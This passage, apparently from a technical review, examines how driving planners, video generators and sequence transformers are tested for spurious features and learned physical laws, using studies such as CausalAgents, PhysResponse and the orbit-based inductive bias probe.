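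Hiding the flagged road users raised SparseDrive's stability only from 0.887 to 0.896. The average distance between its path and the human driver's rose from 0.89 to 0.96 metres, and its collision rate rose from 0% to 0.08%. The researchers regard the last two changes as negligible. They consider distance from the human's path a poor measure of what a planner relies on, because it depends mostly on the car's own motion. But the paths would also get slightly worse if some of the hidden road users had provided useful information. The planner never drove in this test, so the results can't show whether hiding the flagged road users would make it safer.

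CADET removes a road user by setting the numbers that represent it inside SparseDrive to zero and recalculating the path, so the planner may be responding partly to the unfamiliar input. *What Do They See?* (2026) instead uses an image-editing model to erase objects from nuScenes pictures and fill in the background, to keep the input realistic. Using both methods on the same frames would show how much the measured influence depends on how objects are removed.

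### Asking people which road users matter

*CausalAgents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) used human judgement instead of a formula. Five people watched each 20-second recording from Waymo's self-driving cars and marked the road users they thought affected the car's driving. They were told to include doubtful cases, and one mark was enough for a road user to count as causal. Even so, on average only 13% of road users counted as causal. The labellers often disagreed, and 24% of the causal road users were marked by only one person.

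The researchers then deleted all the other road users and had forecasting models predict the car's path from a map and the road users that remained. Each model proposes six paths, and its error is the average distance between the true path and the closest proposal. For a model called MultiPath++, the deletion raised the average error only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, or 5%. But the error in individual scenes changed by an average of 0.141 metres, or 37.5% of the original error. Because the error fell in 43% of scenes, most of these changes cancelled out in the overall average. Across six models, the average change in individual scenes was 25% to 38% of the original error. The error hardly changed in most scenes, but it changed by more than a metre in a few.

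Some of this change may come from the scenes being unusual rather than from learned shortcuts, since streets with so few road users may be rare in the training data. The change was smaller when Roelofs and colleagues deleted fewer road users, which supports this explanation. When they deleted only as many non-causal road users as there were causal ones, the error changed by 0.051 metres on average, compared with 0.145 metres when they deleted the causal ones. Similarly, *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023), which uses labels from a simulator because real ones are hard to obtain, found that recent models were already fairly robust to the removal of single non-causal road users.

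After the deletions, some predicted paths ignored the road layout, which suggests that the models had learned a shortcut, using other vehicles rather than the map to work out where the road was. Removing stationary road users at random during training reduced the typical change for a version of MultiPath++ from 0.226 to 0.183 metres and also lowered its error on the original scenes.

Removing one road user at a time, as CADET does, can miss a cause. Roelofs and colleagues give the example of two pedestrians who both block the car's way. Removing either one changes nothing, because the other is still there. The method can miss faults for the same reason. If a planner brakes whenever it sees at least one mailbox, each mailbox in a scene with two will have an influence of 0. SpurGen doesn't test this, because its scenes have at most one mailbox. Removing objects in groups would solve the problem,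 but removing large groups leaves the unfamiliar, empty streets that complicate the results of *CausalAgents*.

### A parked van that hides a pedestrian

An object can matter without getting in the car's way. For example, a pedestrian might step out from behind a van parked beside the road, 15 metres ahead of the car. With a reaction time of one second and firm braking (7 m/s²), a car needs about 28 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 13 metres from 30 km/h, so a careful driver slows down for the van.

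CADET would probably count this caution as a fault. The van is stationary and outside the car's corridor, so its physics score is close to 0. If slowing for the van is the planner's largest reaction in the scene, the van's influence is 1 and its flag score is also close to 1. CADET would then hide the van from the planner, and the planner would no longer slow down for it. Better sensors wouldn't help, because the van's position and speed are already correct. Comparing environments could make the error more likely, because variation raises the flag score and a driver may reasonably slow down more at night. SpurGen can't reveal this error because it has no objects that matter only indirectly. CADET flagged an average of 1.63 road users per frame in nuScenes, and some of them could be objects that matter only indirectly.

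Human labellers might well mark the van, since they were told to include doubtful cases. But Roelofs and colleagues did not expect them to trace chains of causes. If the self-driving car is behind a queue of five others and the first one brakes, the labellers only have to mark the car directly ahead. The first car can then count as non-causal even though its braking eventually forces the self-driving car to stop. A yes-or-no label also can't express how much an object matters. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) treats relevance as a matter of degree and uses no human labels.

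In a simulator that lets the planner drive, a tester can check whether slowing down is right by running the scene at different speeds and counting collisions. *Fail2Drive* (2026) uses the CARLA driving simulator in this way to test objects that should not affect the car, such as a picture of a child on a bus stop, obstacles that leave the lane clear, and a crowd on the pavement. Each scenario has an ordinary version for comparison. *Fail2Drive* tests the crowd because CARLA includes pedestrians only when they matter to the scenario, so a planner trained in it may learn to react strongly to any pedestrian. A test for the van could use two versions of the same street. In one, a pedestrian sometimes steps out from behind the van, and in the other, the van stands against a wall with no room for anyone behind it. A planner that has learned that the van matters because it can hide a pedestrian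 should slow down more in the first version.

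## Video models tested on simulated collisions and falls

A video generator produces a clip from a text description, one or more starting frames, or both. If the starting frames show a falling ball, the generator must predict where the ball will be in every later frame. Some researchers therefore hope that training on enough video will turn generators into world models, which represent the states and rules behind the pictures and can predict what happens in new situations. Robots could then use them to plan. But a clip can look natural and still be wrong, for example if a ball falls smoothly at half the correct acceleration. In a simulated scene, the tester knows the correct motion and can measure the error.

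### Balls that roll, collide and fall

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, made training videos with Box2D, a physics engine for flat scenes. Each video has 32 frames covering 3.2 seconds and shows one of three events:

- In uniform motion, a ball moves horizontally at constant speed. The free factors are its radius and speed.
- In a collision, two balls move towards each other and bounce apart without losing energy. The free factors are the radius and speed of each ball.
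- In a parabola, a ball starts with a horizontal speed and falls under constant gravity. The free factors are again its radius and starting speed.

All the balls have the same density, so radius determines mass. Mass affects the motion only in collisions, so radius is irrelevant in the other two scenes, just as block size is on the ramp.

The researchers trained separate generators from scratch for each event. These were diffusion models, which gradually turn random noise into a video. A generator receives the first three frames, which are enough to work out each ball's speed, and has to produce the rest. For uniform motion, the correct rule is simply to move the ball the same distance in every frame.

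The training balls had radii from 0.7 to 1.5 and speeds from 1 to 4, in a world 10 units wide. To test extrapolation, the researchers used balls with radii outside the training range (0.3 to 0.6, or 1.5 to 2.0), speeds outside it (0 to 0.8, or 4.5 to 6.0), or both.

A program then finds each ball's centre by averaging the positions of its coloured pixels, and calculates its velocity from the change between frames. The score is

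velocity error = average of |velocity in the generated video − velocity in the simulator|

taken over all balls and all frames in which the balls are fully visible. For collisions, only frames after the impact count. The program makes an error of about 0.010 even on the simulator's own videos of uniform motion, so this is the lowest score one can expect from a generator.

The training sets contained 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million videos, although an appendix gives the two smaller sizes as 3,000 and 30,000. The main comparison used models with 22.5, 89.5 and 310 million parameters. The table shows errors for uniform motion.

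| Source of the video | Error inside the training range | Error outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator (measurement floor) | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 89.5 million parameters, 3 million videos | 0.014 | 0.358 |
| 310 million parameters, 3 million videos | 0.012 | 0.427 |
| Stable Video Diffusion, fine-tuned | 0.051 | 0.908 |

Inside the range, larger models and more data steadily reduced the error, from 0.022 for the smallest model with the smallest training set to 0.012. Outside the range, neither consistently reduced it. The middle-sized model's error went from 0.433 to 0.328 and then to 0.358 as its training set grew, and an extra model with 456 million parameters did no better. The generators' use of compressed frames does not explain these errors, because compressing and restoring the true videos raised the error only from 0.0099 to 0.0105.

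The error of 0.427 is about 35 times the error inside the training range, but smaller than the error from replacing every unfamiliar speed with the nearest speed from training. That method would have an error of 0.6 to 0.7 if a third of the tests changed only the radius and the rest covered the slow and fast ranges evenly. The generators therefore seem to have made some use of the unfamiliar speeds in the starting frames.

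### Gaps in the training speeds

Kang and colleagues also removed speeds from the middle of the range, keeping each training set at 200,000 videos. In the most extreme set, every ball moved at either 1.0 to 1.25 or 3.75 to 4.0. When the starting frames showed a ball at an intermediate speed, the generated ball tended to slow down or speed up towards one of the two training ranges. Models trained with a narrower gap generated most of the missing speeds correctly. Adding back a few intermediate speeds also helped, even when the total number of videos stayed the same.

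For collisions, the researchers treated each pair of starting speeds as a point in a plane and left one or more squares of the plane out of the training data. Errors for the missing points were close to those in the training region if the points lay inside the convex hull of the training points, which is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all of them. Errors outside the hull were large.

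In the experiment with uniform motion, the generator got a speed of 2.5 wrong, even though that speed is also inside the hull, which runs from 1 to 4. An unfamiliar case probably has to be close to some training examples, as well as surrounded by them, for the generator to get it right.

### New combinations of familiar objects

The generators did better with new combinations of objects. Kang and colleagues tested this with PHYRE, a simulator in which balls, bars, jars and sticks fall and collide. Each scene contains a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, which gives 70 possible combinations. The researchers kept 10 for testing and trained the generators on 6, 30 or 60 of the others, with 100,000 videos of each. All objects start at rest, so the generator needs only one starting frame.

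The objects' shapes and colours made it too difficult to measure velocities reliably. Instead, ten people watched every test video and judged, on first impression, whether it obeyed physical laws. The table gives the average share of videos they found implausible.

| Combinations in training | Parameters | Implausible, familiar combinations | Implausible, new combinations | Frame similarity, new combinations |
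|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 456 million | 3% | 67% | 0.943 |
| 30 | 456 million | 3% | 18% | 0.950 |
| 60 | 456 million | 2% | 10% | 0.951 |
| 60 | 89.5 million | 3% | 24% | 0.949 |

Each of the 28 pairs of object kinds occurs in at least one of the six training combinations, but two thirds of the videos of new combinations still looked wrong.

Adding combinations also raised the number of videos from 600,000 to 6 million, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from that of volume. But the generator trained on six combinations already did well on new videos of those six, so more videos of the same kind would probably have added little. Each percentage for new combinations comes from 100 videos covering only ten combinations. The fall from 67% is far too large to be chance, but the difference between 18% and 10% is less certain.

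The last column shows SSIM, a common measure of how closely two frames match, with 1 for identical frames. It hardly changed while the share of implausible videos fell by 57 percentage points. In *RigidBench*, Jain and Wu (2026) gave eight generators, including Veo 3.1 and Seedance 2.0, the first frame of each of 100 rendered scenes and compared the results with a simulator's continuation. Generators with a higher average SSIM had larger errors in the objects' three-dimensional paths, with a correlation of 0.89. Seedance 2.0 Fast followed the simulated paths most closely but had the lowest SSIM. When Jain and Wu fine-tuned another generator on 5,000 simulated videos, its path error fell by about 20%, with almost no change in SSIM.

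Smaller experiments by Kang and colleagues showed that generators can also combine separate events. In one training set, either a blue square moved while a red ball stayed still, or the ball bounced off a wall while the square stayed still. The trained generator correctly showed both objects moving at once. In another experiment, no training video with a bounce contained a red ball. When a test required a red ball to be present during a bounce, the ball sometimes vanished after a collision.

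### What makes a training case the nearest

Kang and colleagues argue that such errors occur because a generator given an unfamiliar scene continues it like the most similar training video, instead of applying a general rule.

Researchers trained a video generator on balls moving right at speeds of 2.5 to 4.0, then gave it starting frames of balls moving right at 1.0 to 2.5. The generated balls sped up towards the training range. When the researchers added mirrored training videos, in which balls moved left, some of the slow balls reversed direction just after the starting frames. The researchers suggest that the closest match for a slow ball may have been a mirrored video.

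That requires measuring closeness in an unusual way. A ball moving right at 1.0 differs in velocity by 1.5 from the slowest training ball moving right, and by 3.5 from the slowest one moving left. If the model matched balls by velocity, no ball would reverse. Mirroring was also the default in the study's other experiments, so reversals may account for part of the error on slow balls in the main test.

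The researchers next tested which features determine the match. They tied two attributes together in training and separated them in the test, much as DiagViB-6 does with digits and hues. For example, they trained a generator on red balls and blue squares, then gave it starting frames with a blue ball or a red square. Immediately after those frames, blue balls turned into squares and red squares turned into balls in all 1,400 test cases.

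When small balls were red and large ones blue in training, the generated balls kept their colour and changed size in all 202 test cases. The researchers tested the other pairs of attributes and ranked them colour, size, velocity, shape. The generator keeps the higher-ranked attribute in a pair and changes the other. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers replaced the part of the generator that compresses frames.

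The ranking is clearest for extreme values, such as speeds of 1.0 and 4.0. With intermediate values, most balls kept both their size and their speed, and a conflict between colour and size changed the size only slightly, but colour still had a large effect on speed. In control experiments with only red balls, both speed and size were correct, so the conflict with colour caused the changes.

The order may depend on how many pixels each change affects. Recolouring a ball changes all of its pixels, but turning a ball into a square that it just fits inside changes only the corners, which make up 21% of the square. To check this explanation, the researchers repeated the test with balls and rings, because turning a ring into a ball means filling the hole. This time, the shape was not always what changed. A red ring could turn into a red ball or a blue ring.

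### Should a blue ball stay a ball?

The objection to tests with tied factors applies here too, because two rules fit all the training videos. One is that an object keeps the shape it has in the starting frames, and the other is that red objects are balls and blue ones are squares.

However, the correct answer is clearer than it was for the digits, where the tester decides whether a classifier should name the digit or its colour. The simulator's rules never change an object's shape, so a blue ball should stay a ball. No object changes shape during any training video, and the starting frames show the ball's shape, so the video model does not need to infer it from the colour. When the model turned the ball into a square, it produced a kind of event that had never occurred in training.

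A generator can still fit the training videos without learning that objects persist. If it infers shape from colour, it makes no errors in training, so training does not push it to copy the shape from the starting frames instead. Training on two kinds of object did not teach persistence, but a more varied set might have. To test this, one could train on many colours and shapes with a few pairings left out, then check whether objects in the missing pairings keep their shape. One could also add blue balls to a small share of the original training videos and measure how many are needed to stop the balls from changing shape.

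Kang and colleagues suggest that shape's low rank among the features models rely on may explain why large video generators often fail to preserve it. The evidence for this is weak, because colour and shape are rarely tied as completely in ordinary video as they were in the tests.

### Small models trained from scratch

Kang and colleagues trained their own models because nobody outside the companies knows exactly which videos a commercial or public generator was trained on. If such a generator did well, the reason might be that its training data included similar videos. But the models they trained were small, and most were trained on only one kind of flat scene at a resolution of 128 by 128 pixels. Their failure does not show that a generator trained on a wider range of videos would fail.

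The researchers tested only one pretrained model, Stable Video Diffusion, which they fine-tuned on uniform motion. Its errors were larger than those of the models trained from scratch, both inside and outside the training range. They attribute this to the large difference between internet videos and their simple scenes.

*What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) also found that a fine-tuned model extrapolated poorly. OpenSora, a public video generator, did much worse when drops were higher, throws faster and ramps steeper than in its simulated training videos, and its acceleration error nearly doubled. Further training with rewards for obeying Newton's laws reduced the errors, which suggests that the training method matters as well as the amount of data. *Learning How the World Evolves* (2026) similarly argues that a network's architecture determines how it extrapolates.

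### Asking a generator for different physics

A tester can also change one physical cause in a request to a trained video generator and measure whether the motion changes accordingly. *PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests ten generators this way on 20 kinds of everyday interaction, such as a sliding book that knocks over a can. It compares their output with a physics simulator, either Genesis or Isaac Sim, rather than with real footage. It changes gravity, friction or initial speed one at a time, with gravity ranging from the Moon's 1.62 m/s² to 24 m/s².

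Each generator receives a first frame and a prompt that states the physical values. The ten generators produced 4,000 videos from 100 cases and four styles of prompt. To recover gravity from a video, the researchers track the objects, simulate the same scene with many values of gravity, and choose the value that best reproduces the motion. They recover friction and speed in the same way.

The other values have to stay fixed during this search. An object sliding on a level surface slows down at a rate of μg, so a deceleration of 3 m/s² fits a friction coefficient of 0.3 with gravity of 10 m/s² just as well as 0.6 with 5 m/s². The search therefore finds the value that would explain the motion if everything else were as requested.

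The error is |recovered value / requested value − 1|. For each generator and scene, the researchers keep the 10% of results that determine the value most clearly, then take the median error across scenes. Any video among them that can't be measured counts as a 100% error. The table shows these errors for four generators and for the simulator's own videos, along with the distance objects moved as a fraction of the correct distance.

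| Videos | Gravity error | Friction error | Speed error | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 3.6% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 0.91 |
| MiniMax-H3 | 73.5% | 68.7% | 76.8% | 0.80 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 81.8% | 77.0% | 53.5% | 0.66 |
| Wan2.2-I2V-A14B | 88.9% | 74.9% | 78.4% | 0.63 |
| PhysRVG | 140.3% | 77.7% | 93.4% | 0.01 |

The lowest error in each column is at least 20 times the error on the simulator's videos. Seven of the ten generators had speed errors above 75%, where 100% is the error for an object that never moves. When asked for Moon gravity, MiniMax-H3 produced motion that fitted an acceleration of 11.8 m/s², more than seven times the correct value.

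Requesting stronger gravity had little or no consistent effect on the ten generators' videos, so a wrong scale alone probably doesn't explain these errors. Li and colleagues compared the order of the requested gravities with the order of those recovered from the videos. The rank correlation was between −0.13 and 0.16 for the generators, compared with 0.77 for the simulator's videos.

They also tested pairs of cases on either side of a threshold. In one pair, a slow book leaves a can on the table and a faster one tips it onto a shelf. A generator that shows the same outcome at both speeds gets half of the individual videos right but no complete pair. PhysRVG's results fit this pattern: near the threshold, it got 50% of individual outcomes right and 0% of pairs. With the same style of prompt, MiniMax-H3 got 67% of individual outcomes right but only 23% of pairs, close to the 25% or so expected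 from tossing a coin for each video.

Wan2.2-I2V-A14B got the most pairs right, 31% with one style of prompt and 42% with another, but these prompts also described the expected outcome. With prompts that gave the physical values but not the outcome, no generator got more than 12% of pairs right. The figures for pairs are less precise than those for motion, because they cover only 51 pairs and the automatic judgement of events agreed with human judgement in 79% of cases.

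*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checks generated videos against formulas instead of a simulator or real footage. The best of eight generators scored 57.76 out of 100 over 40 tasks. In one task, a projectile launched at 45 degrees and landing at its starting height should rise to a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels. This formula holds for any constant gravity, so a generator could pass the task with the wrong gravity. The task can therefore check whether a path is physically possible, but not whether the generator followed the request.

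### When the random seed sets the gravity

*PhysResponse* used one random seed per generator. The seed sets the noise a generator starts from, and another study found that it can affect the physics more than the prompt does. In *PhysWeep*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) asked three older open generators for videos with different physical values, then recovered the values from the videos. Videos from a simulator, used as a reference, passed almost perfectly, with the recovered value rising by an average of 1.0001 when the requested value rose by 1.

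For one seed, the generator CogVideoX produced videos with gravity of about 11.4 m/s², whether the prompt asked for 5, 15 or a value in between. For another seed, gravity was about 7.1 m/s² each time. The average of the two is 9.25 m/s², close to Earth's gravity, so someone who averaged over seeds might conclude that the generator had a reasonable default with some random error.

Khanbayov and Kurban also tested a form of nearest-case imitation in which the recovered value stays at the edge of the familiar range. It did not fit any of the eight combinations of generator and physical quantity for which they had enough data. The other ten combinations produced no videos with measurable motion. The result is limited evidence against imitation, because they could only estimate which values were familiar to the generators. The role of the seed was clear in only five of the eight combinations.

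### Can simulated examples teach the response?

Models may have done poorly in *PhysResponse* partly because they lacked training videos with exact physical values. Li and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a version of Wan2.2 on simulated videos of 16 of their 20 kinds of interaction and added a component that represents the numbers in the prompt. On the four remaining kinds, the model's speed error fell from 93% to between 13% and 16%, depending on the version. Its gravity error fell from 140% to between 40% and 69%.

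The held-out interactions combined familiar objects and ranges of values in new ways, so they did not test extrapolation. Better values did not always lead to better outcomes. With one style of prompt, the share of correct pairs rose from 0% to about 15%. With another, it rose from 8% to 10% in one version and fell from 8% to 5% in the other.

### A lamp in an earthquake

A different group obtained much better results by fine-tuning generators on a single kind of system. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, used a lamp that hangs from a ceiling during an earthquake. A generator receives the first frame and the movement of the ceiling, and has to show how the lamp swings over 12 seconds. The reference is an equation of motion that a program solves numerically:

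θ″ + 2ζωθ′ + ω² sin θ = −(u″/L) cos θ, where ω² = g/L

Here θ is the lamp's angle, u is the ceiling's position, L is the pendulum's effective length and ζ is a small damping constant. Primes stand for rates of change, so u″ is the ceiling's acceleration. The training videos are renderings of the solutions.

The researchers fine-tuned six pretrained generators on 5,206 such videos, with no reward or penalty based on the equation. Before fine-tuning, none could produce a normal swing. Afterwards, the best, Wan, had a typical horizontal error of 18.7 millimetres on 400 new cases, slightly less than the width of a pixel.

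The most direct test of cause and effect changed the shaking halfway through. The researchers kept the first six seconds the same, then halved the shaking, switched it to a different record or stopped it. They compared the resulting change in the generated motion with the change calculated from the equation, and counted a result as accurate if the error was less than half the size of the true change. Wan was accurate in 60 of 63 cases, four other generators in 53 to 63, and SANA in 27.

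They also tested an effect that is easy to miss in small swings. In the usual approximation, a pendulum's period is the same for every swing. In fact it grows with the starting angle, approximately as

T(θ₀) = T₀(1 + θ₀²/16)

with the angle in radians. For a pendulum 1.2 metres long, the exact period is 2.20 seconds when it starts at 10 degrees and 2.36 seconds at 60 degrees. This effect accounted for only 0.74% of the squared displacement in training, and only about 1% of the two-second training segments had swings beyond 45 degrees. Five of the six generators nevertheless reproduced it after seeing two seconds of a true swing. Like the exceptions in the coin game, a small share of informative examples was enough.

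The same generators did much worse when given a single frame of a lamp held at 60 degrees. Only Wan reproduced the longer period, and only for three of four seeds. The lamp did not move in the videos from HunyuanVideo and Helios. The researchers conclude that a generator can learn a law but fail to apply it when it has to infer the starting speed. A generator that has learned how pendulums move could therefore fail a test with one starting frame because it gets the lamp's speed wrong.

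Wan also made errors in brief events such as impacts. The researchers trained it on pendulums and on a block that rocks and strikes the floor. A real block loses some rotation speed at each impact, but the block in Wan's videos lost only 31% of the correct amount.

### Lengths outside the training range

In the training videos for the lamp, the length in the picture always matched a number given to the generator, so the generator could have used either one to determine the period. Li and colleagues separated the two by giving every test case the same number, 1.134 metres, while the lengths in the pictures ranged from 0.70 to 1.76 metres. They then calculated the length that would best explain each generated swing. The calculated lengths closely followed those in the pictures, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.99.

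This may help explain why generators in *PhysResponse* responded so poorly to numbers in prompts. The first frame shows a pendulum's length but not the strength of gravity, so a generator that doesn't use the number in the prompt has no other information about gravity. Kang and colleagues also tried giving their collision model the starting state as numbers or text. Neither reduced the model's error inside the training range, and both increased it outside that range.

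The lamp experiments are also evidence against nearest-case imitation. Training lengths ran from 0.81 to 1.51 metres, so a generator that imitated the nearest case would make a 1.76-metre pendulum swing as if it were 1.51 metres long. For pendulums of 0.70 and 1.76 metres, the lengths that best fit the videos from Wan, HunyuanVideo and Helios were always outside the training range in the correct direction. Wan's median error was at most 6.3%, while the nearest training lengths were 14% to 17% away from the true lengths.

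Pretraining seems to have helped models handle cases unlike their training videos. Li and colleagues trained two further models on the lamp videos without a pretrained generator. On ordinary validation cases, the two models' errors were about half of Wan's. But in 36 tests at the two extreme lengths, they went beyond the training range only 14 to 18 times, while Wan did so in all 36. When a scene contained three lamps, both models merged them into one in the centre, where the lamp had been in every training video. All six pretrained generators kept the lamps separate.

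Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because Stable Video Diffusion was also pretrained and extrapolated worse than Kang and colleagues' small models. The fine-tuning methods differed. Li and colleagues left the original weights unchanged and trained small additions to them, which may preserve more of what a generator learned from ordinary video. Their extreme pendulum lengths were also fairly close to the training range, whereas the earlier study trained on ball speeds up to 4.0 and tested speeds up to 6.0. Testing the adapted generators on much longer pendulums would show how far they can extrapolate.

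## A transformer tested on simulated planetary orbits

An orbit can be written as a list of positions, so a test that uses orbits needs no images or object-tracking software. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on such lists. It learned to predict planets' positions almost perfectly. The researchers then tested whether it had also learned Newton's laws, which govern the orbits.

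The training data came from 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The simulator leaves out the planets' pull on each other, which is tiny compared with the star's. It records every position at intervals of either a week or six months. Each coordinate runs from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun) and is divided into 7,000 bins. The network has 109 million parameters. It treats each bin as a token, an item in a fixed vocabulary, much as a language model treats words.

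### Accurate positions without forces

On new solar systems, the transformer's R² was above 0.9999. A high R² is easy to get here because planets move little between observations. Judging by the errors that Vafa and colleagues list, a rule that predicts no movement would have an R² of about 0.998. The transformer's squared error was still about 6,000 times smaller than that rule's one step ahead and roughly 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

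But even perfect predictions would not show that it had learned Newton's laws. Kepler described planetary orbits decades before Newton, without a law of gravity. Each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and its place on the ellipse at time t after its closest approach follows from

2πt/T = E − e sin E

where T is the orbital period, e measures how elongated the ellipse is, and E is an angle that determines the position. Newton's law gives the force between the star and the planet:

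F = G m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Kepler's equation contains no force, but the simulator used it to calculate the orbits. A network could therefore predict every position in the data correctly by the same method, without representing forces at all.

The two descriptions agree on every training sequence, as colour and friction would on the ramp if the factory never swapped a colour. But only Newton's law also gives the force on a planet and the path it would take if something pushed it off course.

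### The inductive bias probe

A few labelled examples are compatible with many different rules. The kind of rule a learner tends to choose in this situation is its inductive bias. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network that has learned Newton's laws should choose rules based on the quantities in those laws. Their test, the inductive bias probe, has five steps:

1. Specify the world model to test for, including which inputs are in the same state. For an orbit, the state consists of the masses, the relative position and the relative velocity.
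2. Generate a small dataset whose labels depend only on the state. In the simplest version, each state gets a 0 or a 1 at random, and all inputs in that state share the label.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on this dataset.
4. Record the copy's predictions for inputs that were not in the dataset.
5. Repeat with new random labels, then compare the predictions for pairs of inputs.

The probe does not count correct answers, because a small dataset may contain no label for a new input's state. It measures whether the network groups inputs by state, using two scores:

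- The score for respecting states (R-IB) is the share of same-state pairs that receive the same prediction.
- The score for distinguishing states (D-IB) is 1 minus the share of different-state pairs that receive the same prediction.

For example, suppose a counter moves along a line with three positions, starting at position 1. The moves "right" and "right, stay" both lead to position 2, while "right, right" and "right, right, stay" both lead to position 3. Suppose a network mistakes "stay" for another step to the right, so it treats "right, stay" as position 3. There are four ways to label positions 2 and 3, and the network is fine-tuned once on each. Its predictions are:

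| Labels of positions 2 and 3 | right | right, stay | right, right | right, right, stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two same-state pairs give eight comparisons over the four tasks. The predictions agree in six of them, so R-IB is 6/8 = 0.75. The four different-state pairs give 16 comparisons, and the predictions agree in 12, so D-IB is 1 − 12/16 = 0.25.

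A perfect network would have an R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of only 0.5, because two different states get the same random label half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. In the example, random guessing gives an R-IB of 0.5, so the rescaled R-IB is (0.75 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.5. The rescaled D-IB is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. Both scores are needed because a network that always predicts 0 has a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of 0.

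### The probe applied to orbits

Two orbits are almost never in exactly the same state, so here the probe compares degrees of similarity. Vafa and colleagues generated 100 datasets of 100 labelled examples, where each label was a weighted sum of the six numbers in the state, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on each dataset. They also fitted a simple reference predictor that received the true state. The transformer should have given similar predictions for inputs where the reference predictor did, but often it did not. It gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

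In a second test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict forces, using the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system with the correct force given at 1% of the points. They scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the effect of the masses. The Earth's distance from the Sun varies by only about 3%, so the force on it always points at the Sun and has nearly the same strength, yet the transformer's predictions were poor. A predictor that averaged the forces at the two labelled points with the most similar true states did well, so the labels contained enough information.

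### Five formulas for gravity

Next, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems. They used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find a law that described its predictions. They repeated the search on five samples of 1,000 predictions. In the table, m₁ is the planet's mass and m₂ is the star's.

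| Predictions | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Transformer, sample 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Transformer, sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Transformer, sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Transformer, sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Transformer, sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |
| Predictor given the true state, all five samples | m₁m₂/r² |

The last row shows that the search can find the right law when the predictions follow it. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, which goes further than the evidence. A single fine-tuned network made all the predictions on random samples from the same test set, so it applied the same function each time. The five different formulas more likely mean that no short formula described its predictions well. The second formula, for instance,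 is nearly constant. It equals 0.5403 for every planet in this data, because none has a mass above 0.001 solar masses.

The comparison with the reference predictor is also uneven, because that predictor received the masses directly. The transformer could not infer a planet's mass from its positions, since mass has almost no effect on the planet's path, just as a block's weight cancels out on the ramp. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two labelled points from every test system in the fine-tuning data, but the transformer would still have had to memorise a separate constant for each system.

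Another of their experiments largely answers this objection. They trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses. Both bodies move visibly around their common centre, and the heavier one stays closer to it, so one can calculate the ratio of the masses from the positions and their sum from the period. The probe's results were still poor, and symbolic regression gave a force proportional to m₁/exp(r).

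Vafa and colleagues also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models from 2025. For each of five orbits, a model received 450 positions and the strength of the force at 10 of them, without being told that the numbers were forces. Within one orbit, force times squared distance is constant, so one force value is enough to calculate the others. Most of the predictions for the other positions were poor, but the test was small and newer models have since replaced these three.

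### Positions on a line and Othello boards

The probe can be applied to any system whose true state is known. Vafa and colleagues also used it on the counter from the example above, with up to five positions, and on Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing tiles on 64 squares and each move can change the colour of tiles already there. The networks are given only the list of squares played, not the state of the board. After the transformer was trained on 20 million games, its top predicted next move was legal 99.9% of the time.

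The table shows the rescaled scores. "From scratch" means a network had no training before it received the probe's small datasets. LSTM and Mamba-2 are networks that read a sequence one item at a time and update a memory.

| Network | Line, respecting states | Line, distinguishing states | Othello, respecting states | Othello, distinguishing states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, from scratch | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
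| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, pretrained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

All the networks did well on lines with very few positions and worse as the number of positions grew, although the next moves they predicted on a five-position line were always legal. In Othello, pretraining did not improve the transformer's score for respecting states and lowered its score for distinguishing them.

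One possible reason is that predicting legal moves doesn't require knowing the whole board. Two different boards can allow the same next moves, and a network trained only to predict moves may treat them as equivalent. The transformer's scores for distinguishing boards fit this explanation: 0.46 when the boards allowed the same moves and 0.63 when they did not. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

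In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) traced this pattern to training. They trained their own Othello transformer and found that it represented squares less accurately when those squares did not affect which moves were legal next. Predicting the next move gives the network almost no training signal about such squares. The network learns about them only because they matter for later moves, or because it uses the same parameters at every point in the game.

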